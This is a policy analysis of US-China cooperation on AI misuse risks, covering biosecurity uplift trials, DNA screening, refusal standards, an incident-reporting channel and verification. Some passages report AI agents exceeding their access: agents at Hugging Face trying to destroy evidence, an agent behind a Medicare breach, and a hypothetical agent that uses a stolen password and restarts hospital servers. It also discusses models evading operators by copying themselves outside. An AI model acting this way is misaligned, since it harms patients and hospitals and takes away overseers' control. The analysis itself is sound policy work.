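*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. For eight weeks, both groups worked without a teacher on harmless versions of the skills needed to produce a virus.

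The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate, so the result does not prove that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

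The team then pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis it had not planned beforehand. The result suggests that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 100 out of 1,000 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 142 would succeed with AI as well, but the interval runs from 74 to 262. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The benefit was probably real but modest.

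Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in manual skills that are easier to watch than to read about. But researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND studied the participants' conversations and found that the models also often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This is worrying because newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, while beginners' manual skills will not improve as quickly.

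Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people overestimate how much of a barrier manual skill is. Their example is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. The case shows that one determined amateur can achieve more than a typical trial volunteer. It doesn't refute the trial's results, because explosives are a different problem from living organisms and Brent and McKelvey published before those results came out.

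The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

### What developers have reported

AI companies added safeguards in 2025 before the evidence was clear, because they could not rule out that a new model would help a beginner make a weapon. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI did so for ChatGPT Agent in July, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

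NTI reports that in September 2026 Anthropic documented, for the first time, misuse of its models that could support the development of biological weapons. Google described a single user who had tried to create a guide to making a biological weapon. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model answered because the research could also have had a legitimate purpose. These reports show that there is demand for such help, but they are weak evidence of whether any of the users could have succeeded.

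### What evaluators have found in Chinese models

Chinese evaluators have started to measure the same dangers. Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests, no model crossed a red line, but the testers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry.

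American government testers have studied Chinese models too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a set of expert problems in physics, chemistry and biology. A high score on such a test shows that a model is good at science, but not whether it would help a terrorist or how much difference its help would make.

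MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored when it answered in Chinese. These were different tests of different models, but they suggest that a company can train its models to avoid forbidden political subjects without training them to refuse weapons requests as reliably. American officials should therefore not assume that China's strict content rules already prevent this kind of misuse.

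### Screening orders for DNA

A model's advice is less useful to an attacker who can't get the materials. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialised companies, which can check each order against databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the company looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many of the largest suppliers do this voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have included the Chinese companies BGI and GenScript.

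Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains the weakness of this arrangement from inside the industry. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business, and one careless supplier can undo the work of the rest. AI may also help people design dangerous sequences that don't resemble anything in the databases. Gammack wants the government to require screening.

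On 5 November 2026, the American government introduced a policy requiring researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify their customers and screen their orders. Agencies will phase the policy in over 340 days, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that NIST would get the money to carry it out. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, but Congress already has draft legislation that would, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

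China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers of listed equipment and biological agents to register and forbids individuals to own them, which makes it stricter about ownership than the American policy. The law is less specific about DNA orders because it contains no general duty to screen them.

Both governments could do most of this without exchanging secrets. Each could require its suppliers to check every customer's identity, screen orders against public lists of pathogens and keep records of suspicious orders. Neither would need to disclose any sequence that only its own experts know to be dangerous. A customer refused by an American supplier could then expect the same checks from a Chinese supplier.

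Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that trade could achieve much of this without diplomacy, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American requirements. She also recommends following international technical standards, which Beijing would find easier to adopt than American rules. But trade may work less well with China than with other countries, because Congress has also moved to keep federal money away from some Chinese biotechnology companies, and a supplier that cannot sell to American laboratories has little reason to meet American requirements.

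### Common tests, refusals and training data

A shared test of whether models give dangerous help is harder to arrange. Experts choose questions whose answers would help someone make a weapon, so even a list without answers could guide an attacker. Publishing the list would also spoil the test, because a developer could train a model to refuse those exact questions without making it refuse similar ones.

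*US to evaluate upcoming models* describes US government tests that focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons and draw on agencies such as the Departments of Defense and Energy. The testers have not disclosed which benchmarks they will use. China requires safety assessments of many public AI services, but its evaluators have tended to treat information about hazardous chemicals as forbidden content.

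The two countries could still agree on what a test should measure and how bad a result must be to delay a release. Each could then write its own questions, test its own companies' models and share only the scores. They could also repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with current American and Chinese models. Because the trial used harmless materials, scientists from both countries could run it together, and neither government would have to trust the other's report of the result.

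It would be easier for the two countries to agree on categories of questions that models should refuse. China's standard for generative AI services already requires each developer to keep a bank of questions its service should not answer, and sets a target of refusing at least 95% of them. Regulators wrote the standard mainly for illegal and political content, but they could add a category for weapons. American federal law sets no such target, and companies decide for themselves what their models refuse.

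A joint list should specify which kinds of help are prohibited, since a ban on whole subjects would stop a vet from asking about anthrax in cattle. For chemicals, the two governments could start from the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention. For biology, each government already publishes a list of pathogens it controls, and officials could compare the two lists without revealing anything new.

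Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. China's 2024 safety framework recommends this, while the United States has no comparable federal rule. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that filtering made a small open model much harder to retrain for dangerous biology without noticeably weakening it in other subjects. Filtering is especially useful for open-weight models, because users can remove their refusals after release.

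A model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information that a user supplies, and removing too much biology would make the model less useful to doctors. The governments could agree on the categories of material to leave out, but they should not exchange a detailed catalogue of hazardous papers, because it would help an attacker.

### Codes for laboratories

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are the best existing example of Chinese and American cooperation on biological risk. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, completed them in 2021 with scientists from about 20 countries. The ten principles include obeying the law, training staff, managing risks throughout a project and taking care when publishing results. They are voluntary and leave each institution to write its own detailed code.

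The guidelines show that experts from the two countries could agree on biosecurity even while their governments were blaming each other for the pandemic. They also show that such an agreement may require little. China has promoted the guidelines among members of the Biological Weapons Convention, but neither country makes its laboratories follow them.

Both countries also have stricter rules of their own. China's Biosecurity Law sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. According to another edition of Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the United States replaced its earlier rules on dangerous research in July 2026 with a single policy based on a project's possible consequences. Officials from the two countries could compare how they would classify hypothetical projects, including ones in which a scientist uses an AI model, without discussing any real laboratory.

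### Trump's proposal for verification by AI

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise after more than two decades of American resistance. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

Very little followed the proposal. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a long-time observer of the convention's meetings, reports that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. The American delegation submitted no paper on the proposal when the convention's working group met in Geneva that December. The group was set up in 2022, and its seven topics include compliance and verification, as CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) notes.

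The United States held a lunchtime event instead. The programme, in *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025) from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), included the question "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested using AI to help governments fill in their yearly reports, spot worrying research and improve DNA screening. He raised verification only at the end and did not connect it with AI. Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. The working group failed to finish its report and postponed its remaining work to 2026.

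AI could still help with verification by analysing the data much faster than people can, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. But a government would have to supply that data, and one hiding a weapons programme would leave out the important parts, so faster analysis would not replace the right to visit laboratories.

It is unclear whether Beijing ever answered the proposal directly. China had already called for a negotiated verification system. In 2022 its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, complained that the United States was the only country opposed to one, according to Curierul Național's *Li Song, ambasadorul Chinei pentru dezarmare*. Trump's speech could therefore have been an opening, but China wants rules that all members negotiate and would be unlikely to let an American AI system assess Chinese laboratories.

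### Accusations about weapons and COVID-19

Trump's wording made China less likely to reply favourably. Just before making the proposal, he blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", a reference to the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. China's government rejects that theory, and in April 2025 it published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States. Scientists have not established the virus's origin, and China has not provided all the data that the World Health Organization requested.

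The dispute about weapons is older. For years the US State Department has questioned whether China ended a past biological weapons programme, while China denies that it had one. In 2022 Li Song said that the United States carried out more military biological activity than any other country, and cited Russian claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Fluegel calls the Russian campaign disinformation. The State Department has also refused to certify that China complies with the chemical treaty, citing research on drugs and toxins with possible military uses, so suspicion remains even though that treaty has inspectors.

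Competition over AI could make this worse. NTI argues that Beijing may suspect American intentions in biology if Washington seeks a decisive lead in AI and excludes China. Even sensible safeguards could cause offence. NTI reports that Anthropic considers a user's country of origin when it assesses suspicious biological research. That may help investigators, but a Chinese vaccine laboratory could see it as evidence that American companies treat Chinese scientists as suspects.

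An agreement about terrorists could leave out both the origin of COVID-19 and the two countries' military research. The DNA screening rules would work the same whichever government was right about these disputes. Leaving the disputes out would be harder after a new outbreak of uncertain cause, when each side might suspect the other and the public would demand an explanation.

Beijing also gives this risk less attention than Washington does. A Chinese government white paper on arms control linked AI with dangerous chemicals but did not mention AI in its section on biology. AI Safety in China suggests that the government may have included the chemical link to highlight China's leading role in an OPCW workshop on AI, and notes that other Chinese bodies have discussed AI and biology, so the omission is weak evidence of indifference. But the white paper does suggest that Beijing already wants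 to be seen as a leader on chemical safety, which an American negotiator could use.

### Applying the five tests

The results below are for misuse by non-state actors. Suspected government weapons programmes would fail the second test and do badly on the fourth.

| Test | Biological misuse | Chemical misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments think the harm serious | **Mostly passes.** Both have laws against it, though Chinese texts on AI give it less attention. | **Passes.** Both belong to a treaty with inspectors, and China has taken a lead on AI and chemicals. |
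| The harm falls on both and is not a weapon | **Passes**, because an epidemic would spread, though each side may suspect the other of starting it. | **Mostly passes.** Both face terrorists, but an attack in one country would not physically harm the other. |
| The sides can discuss it without handing over capability | **Partly.** Screening rules and scores are safe to share. Test questions and unpublished sequences are not. | **Partly**, though the treaty's public lists make the subject easier to discuss. |
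| Each side can check the other's promises | **Partly.** Outsiders can test public models, but not how suppliers handle every order. | **Partly.** Inspectors can visit declared plants, but they have no role in checking AI models. |
| The remedy costs both about the same | **Mostly passes** for DNA screening and refusals. Limits on open-weight models would cost China more. | **Mostly passes**, with the same exception. |

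DNA screening is a good candidate for an agreement partly because it would be useful even if the optimistic reading of the laboratory trial is right and chatbots add little to a beginner's ability. It would still stop some attackers who learned from books or had scientific training. The governments could therefore act without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

The weak result on the fourth test matters less here than it would for a limit on advanced AI. If China promised to screen DNA orders and failed to, the United States would still benefit from screening its own and would have given up no military advantage. It would remain exposed to an attacker who bought from a careless Chinese supplier, as it is now.

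## How would an incident channel work?

The two governments can set up an incident channel without first deciding whether they fear misuse or loss of control more. When a hospital's computers fail, the cause could be a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or an AI agent acting outside its instructions. The evidence may look the same in each case for the first few hours. A government can report the damage and ask for help stopping it before anyone knows who or what is responsible.

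The two governments announced a channel in September 2026 but have published almost nothing about how it will work. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. After the meeting, the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI in general, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

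### Why a malfunction can look like an attack

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua prefers to start by cooperating against misuse by non-state actors, but she argues for a channel because governments may mistake system failures for hostile acts. In her essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), she warns that such mistakes may become more common. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, officials will find it harder to distinguish a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. Her later article gives three examples of failures that could be misread this way: a false warning, a misclassification, and an unintended cyber operation by an AI system. A distrustful government with little time and information might retaliate for an accident.

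The technical evidence often won't quickly settle the matter. A network address identifies the server an attack came through, but spies, criminals and ordinary companies all rent servers from the same providers. An agent may also destroy the evidence, as some of the agents at Hugging Face tried to do. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

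Xiao's argument is weaker when tensions are low. Governments usually take weeks or months to blame another country for a cyberattack, and they seldom respond with force. The danger is much greater during a confrontation, such as one over Taiwan, when both armed forces would expect an attack to begin with their networks.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents could fall into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. Officials could sort events this way afterwards, but a duty officer has to send a warning before knowing which category an event belongs to. The channel therefore has to accept reports of events that may turn out to be attacks.

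### The AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

The most developed American proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent body with four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely exchanging information about risks, incidents and each country's rules;
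3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

Only the third is an incident channel in the narrow sense, but it would work badly without the others. A Chinese official who received an alert about "loss of control" might think it concerned the spread of weapons knowledge, since China's safety framework has used the phrase that way. Routine exchanges would give staff practice and let them check whether their contact details still work. Reviews would give each side some evidence of whether the other's earlier messages were accurate.

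A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would run the dialogue. Its subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry would cover both military and civilian subjects. Existing defence channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a drone that flies too close to a ship. The two governments would introduce these arrangements in phases.

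In an earlier paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh propose a smaller, voluntary channel that carries only technical facts and creates no enforceable commitments. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, theft of models by third parties, and unintended effects across borders, but not clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state.

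Paul Triolo, the technology analyst, hopes the talks will produce a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments also define red lines on subjects such as cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for the next phase and would settle for standing ties between technical experts in government agencies. Such ties are enough to begin sending warnings, because officials can tell each other about a failing hospital network without first agreeing on red lines.

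### The maritime agreement and the unanswered calls

Godek and Elmgren take the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as their model. The US and Chinese defence ministries signed it in January 1998 to make encounters between their ships and aircraft safer. Under the agreement, officers meet regularly to review recent encounters and discuss how to avoid accidents. Godek and Elmgren conclude from arrangements like this that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow, and both find it useful.

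The maritime agreement has been much less useful in a crisis. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. Diplomats negotiated their release, rather than the officers who met under the agreement. The officers held a special meeting in Guam that September to discuss how to prevent another collision.

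The meetings have also stopped for long periods. In December 2020, Chinese officers did not attend an online session after a disagreement about the agenda. Beijing cancelled the talks in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024. Encounters were becoming more dangerous during much of that gap. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

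The telephone lines have also failed in crises. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the Hainan collision. A separate line between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. In February 2023 the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to use that line after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. China's armed forces did not connect the call, according to a ChinaTalk article by Kimmel, a former American diplomat. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

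Beijing refused to talk in 1999, when it was the injured party, and in 2023, when its own balloon had caused the trouble. It could therefore ignore an AI warning out of anger or embarrassment. Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies because political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. That would probably help a little, but Kimmel notes that China also suspended climate and law-enforcement talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

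A written message may be a better remedy, since officials can read it and act on it even while refusing to speak to the sender. The United States and Russia have exchanged written notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres since 1988, mostly about routine matters such as missile tests. In 2013 they agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents as well, and in 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Officials can therefore also use a channel designed for accidents to object to a hostile act, though Elmgren and Koh would keep such disputes out of the channel they propose.

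Beijing may also ask for something in return for taking part, as it has done with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh argue that the best protection against this is for both governments to feel about equally at risk, because neither would then see the channel as a favour to the other.

### What should trigger a warning?

The two governments have to agree on which events are serious enough to report. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on events that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to stop working.

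Liu Chong directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at CICIR, the think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. He doubts that anyone can draw a fixed line and prefers a system in which responses change with the risk, according to Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국* (2026), a Korean report based on the South China Morning Post's coverage of his proposal. He wants the two countries to agree on how much autonomy is dangerous, which model behaviours count as security incidents, and when developers should slow or stop training. They would not have to share core technology or model parameters.

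The three approaches give different results for the same event. Liu wants the two governments to set the standards together, so the last column shows only one possible version.

| Event | Triolo's trigger | Chan's trigger | A version of Liu's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gets into a statistics website in the other country | Warning | No warning | Low: include it in a monthly report |
| An agent shuts down a hospital in the other country | Warning | Warning | High: warn at once |
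| An agent leaves its test environment but stays on its maker's own network | No warning | No warning | Medium: report it within days |
| Criminals steal a leading model's weights | No warning until an agent uses the model to break in | No warning until there is serious harm | High: warn at once |

Triolo's trigger is easy to apply because investigators can usually establish that an agent entered a system without permission long before they know how much damage it did. But it could produce many warnings. OpenAI searched billions of agent runs to find the Australian Medicare breach, and even a tiny rate of unauthorised access across that many runs would overwhelm a small office. Chan's trigger would produce far fewer warnings, but often only after patients had been harmed.

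Liu's approach deals with both problems, but officials would have to choose the right level under pressure, and a government embarrassed by an incident would be tempted to choose a low one. His approach also includes decisions about stopping training, which go far beyond a warning system. Washington could use his levels for notifications without accepting any duty to slow down its companies.

Elmgren and Koh would reserve the term "incident" for a single event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A model that gradually becomes less reliable would not qualify. This definition is close to Chan's, except that it covers danger as well as actual harm. A sensible first version of the channel would send immediate warnings about events that meet this definition and cover the break-ins that concern Triolo in a regular written exchange. Neither government would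 then have to prove serious damage before mentioning a break-in, and duty officers would not have to issue an urgent alert for each one.

### Who sends the warning, and how quickly?

Bessent's description assumes that the warning comes from the government of the country that developed the model. That government can reach the company, which has the agent's instructions and records. But the victim will often notice first, as Hugging Face did in July. The channel should also let either government ask whether the other recognises an attack, without accusing it of anything.

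Before one government can warn the other, the developer must notice the problem and report it, officials must decide whether it meets the threshold, and somebody must write and approve the message. If a foreign minister or president has to approve each warning, even the fastest connection between the capitals will save very little time. The two sides could authorise duty officers to send a first notice within an hour of learning of a serious incident and correct it later. Sisson proposes quickly informing both leaders of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

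The first notice could be short:

- when the incident began and whether it is still going on;
- which systems it has affected, and in which places;
- the network addresses and accounts involved;
- what the sender has done to stop it;
- what help the sender wants;
- how certain the sender is of each point.

Nothing on this list requires a company to describe how it built its model. The notice could also leave out customers' names, the agent's full instructions and how the victim detected it. Triolo told VOA that a channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. American officials will worry that a warning to the Cyberspace Administration could reach Chinese intelligence, and Chinese officials will worry that their warnings could reach the NSA.

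Software flaws are the hardest case. If the agent broke in through a flaw that nobody else knows about, the victim needs enough detail to close it, but the same detail would help the victim's government attack others. The sender could advise the hospital to disconnect a particular service while the software's maker prepares a repair. This advice would still give a skilled reader a clue about the flaw, so the sender has to weigh the harm to patients against the clue's possible misuse.

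A warning also shouldn't have to admit fault. Elmgren and Koh would exclude attribution from their proposed channel. After the Hainan collision, Beijing demanded an apology before it would release the American crew. Washington eventually wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the aircraft's landing without verbal permission, but did not accept blame for the collision. Negotiating over such wording would be far worse while a hospital's computers were down. The governments could agree in advance that a notice is not an admission of responsibility, and argue about compensation later.

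### Reporting at home

A government can't warn another government about an incident that its own companies haven't reported to it. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, at a NIST workshop, distinguishes two ways for companies to pass on what they know. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others so that all can learn. Incident reporting, which an incident channel depends on, is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event.

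American reporting requirements are patchy. A California law signed in 2025 gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if it created an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even 24 hours is too long for a hospital whose network is failing, and the state office has no line to the Chinese government. A deadline would also have done little about the Medicare breach, because it runs only from when a company knows of an incident, and OpenAI found this one only in a later review.

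China requires faster reporting, but its rules mainly concern damage to the operator's own network. Since November 2025, operators of critical networks have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, and most other operators within four hours. A Chinese hospital would therefore have to report quickly that an agent had disabled its computers, but a Chinese developer whose agent had attacked a hospital in Ohio might have no equally clear duty to report it. Elmgren and Koh consider both countries' reporting arrangements underdeveloped, but they would start building the channel anyway because waiting for better arrangements could take too long.

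The next problem is who would receive the reports. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments: the people who understand advanced models have little power, and those with power can't evaluate the models. Xiao uses the same phrase and adds that much of the knowledge is in companies and universities.

In the United States, CAISI has the most experience of testing advanced models, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily and it can't stop them from releasing a model. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new director in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. The NSA has more authority and a great deal of technical skill, but its work includes breaking into foreign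 networks, which makes it an awkward contact for Beijing. Bessent has access to Trump, but he has only a small staff and his department doesn't normally deal with AI.

Responsibility in China is also divided among several agencies. The foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks but has neither the technical knowledge nor the rank to direct the others. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services and has a short route to Xi through his chief of staff, Cai Qi. The security and police ministries have their own cyber specialists. China presents its AI safety association abroad as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes, but the association is a network of research bodies and does no testing itself. An American expert trying to reach an equivalent organisation would have to choose one of its members.

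Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with specialists on each side. The State Department and CAISI would deal with China's foreign ministry and Cyberspace Administration. The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear risk centre, so it has some of the necessary equipment and routines. Xiao would start smaller, by having the relevant agencies name emergency contacts. This is probably the right first step, because neither government would have to settle its internal disputes over AI before publishing contact details.

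### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company has told an AI agent to compare the prices of medical equipment around the world. The agent can't get records from a hospital in Chengdu, finds an administrator's password and uses it to log in. It then restarts several servers to get past a lock. The times below assume that both governments have duty officers and that the companies cooperate immediately.

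| Hours after the failure | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At 2 a.m. in Chengdu, patient records disappear from the hospital's screens. | It is 11 a.m. in San Francisco. The company believes the task is going normally. |
| 1 | Doctors switch to paper, and ambulances go elsewhere. The hospital reports the failure to the authorities. | Nobody knows that anything is wrong. |
| 3 | Two connected hospitals fail. Investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia, and some suspect an American attack. | The agent is still running. |
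| 4 | The Cyberspace Administration sends the times, affected systems and network addresses, and asks for help. | A duty officer confirms receipt and asks the cloud provider who is renting the servers. |
| 6 | Engineers disconnect the remaining hospitals. | The provider identifies the company, which stops the agent and preserves its records. |
| 8 | Officials receive a reply from Washington. | Officials send the time the agent stopped, the password it used and a list of the files it changed. |
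| 10 | Engineers confirm that the traffic stopped at the stated time, and find the changed files. | The company checks whether it has other agents doing similar work. |
| 24 | The hospitals have restored their most urgent services. | The two sides agree on a date for a joint review. |

Without the channel, Chinese engineers could still have complained to the cloud provider. National computer emergency teams also exchange reports about attacks, so the technical help might have arrived anyway. The channel's main advantage is that an official who can speak for Washington answers at hour 4, when some people in Beijing already suspect an attack.

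China would have sent the same notice if a gang had stolen the company's account and ordered the agent to disable the hospital. The company would still have stopped the agent, and only the explanation in Washington's reply would have changed. Officials could decide weeks later whether to record the case as misuse or loss of control.

If the company had noticed the restart immediately, Washington could have sent a warning within the first hour, and the other two hospitals might have disconnected in time. The channel could not have saved the first hospital in either case. Preventing that failure would have required the company to restrict the agent's access, or the hospital to protect its passwords better.

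### Why Beijing might not believe the reply

A government that had attacked the hospitals deliberately could use the same channel to blame an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks that out of 100 incidents like this, 30 would be deliberate American attacks and 70 would be accidents. Washington would report an accident in all 70 accidents and in 24 of the 30 attacks. Of those 94 reports, 24 would be false, or about 26%, so receiving one would barely reduce Beijing's original suspicion of 30%.

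Details that Chinese engineers can check are more persuasive than diplomatic assurances. Suppose Washington could supply an accurate list of changed files in 63 of the innocent cases but would do so in only 6 of the guilty ones, because the list might expose its hacking tools. After receiving such a list, Beijing would lower its estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate to 6 in 69, or about 9%. These figures are invented, and a clever attacker might prepare a convincing list in advance. Still, the example suggests that officials should spend less effort on assurances and more on deciding which technical records they are willing to send.

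Even accurate records can't establish what people intended. They might show that no one typed an order to attack the hospitals, but an intelligence agency could have chosen a vague task hoping the agent would break in. If the incident happened during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese commanders might reject the explanation however good the records were, and they would still have to decide what to do about the hospitals.

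## Can promises be checked without giving away technology?

In the hospital example, Beijing could compare Washington's account with files on Chinese computers. But most promises about AI concern what happens on the other side's computers, where checking is harder and may reveal secrets. The two governments could already verify a fair amount about each other's tests and safeguards. They can't yet reliably verify that the other side is keeping to a limit on training, the promise that would do most to prevent systems nobody can stop.

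Whether a promise can be checked is a separate question from whether checking or keeping it gives away technology. If an American and a Chinese laboratory jointly trained a model to follow instructions, each could see that the other was doing its share, but both would also learn how to make a more useful product. Neither side would learn anything from an agreement to switch off a data centre, but the owner could secretly move the chips elsewhere.

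### What safety work can teach a rival

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways safety research can help a competitor. Training a model on people's ratings can teach it to refuse weapons requests, but also to repeat Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can also be used to improve that ability. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to a country short of advanced chips.

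Safer technology can also encourage riskier behaviour. American officials declined to share nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it had better control over launches. Similarly, American methods might make an AI system seem reliable enough that a Chinese commander would put it into a weapon when he otherwise would not have.

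RAND accepts that Chinese researchers may well discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter if progress speeds up. It prefers discussions of risk management, red lines and incident reporting, from which Americans might also learn. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) worry about a second kind of leak, in which a participant reveals how capable a country's models are. If a company mentions at a meeting that it has begun testing whether its models can help with pathogens, the others may conclude that its newest model is capable enough to need the test.

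Tests of whether a model can evade its operators, for example by copying itself to an outside server, are safer to share with a rival than tests of offensive abilities, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon. Evaluators often coach a model to do its best, so a good method for testing hacking may also show a rival how to get better hacking out of its own models. The rival has much less use for models that are better at escaping its own staff. Sharing tests of evasion still carries some risk, because methods for measuring whether a model can act alone may help people build better agents.

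Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical work and judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on research into verification and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations. A verification tool usually confirms something one side has already claimed, so it need not reveal much new information. The main danger is that one side hides a flaw in the tool that lets it cheat and still pass. Publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk.

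Evaluations are harder because the best way to measure a model's ability can also increase it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Evaluators use this instruction to test what a model can do, and some developers have built it into their products.

| Kind of work | RAND | Guest and Williams | Bucknall and colleagues |
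|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Risky where a test could help train the ability it measures | Share tests of evading oversight before tests of offensive ability | Harder than verification, but easier on subjects such as bias |
| Safeguards | Share procedures before techniques | Filters add little ability, but a government could use them for censorship | Rivals could share standards for protecting weights and tests of monitoring systems |
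| Verification tools | No ranking | No ranking | Among the easiest, if the design is open |
| Alignment research | Risky, because the same methods can improve a model | Depends on the method; detecting abnormal behaviour is fairly safe | Not one of the four areas, but some methods also raise performance |

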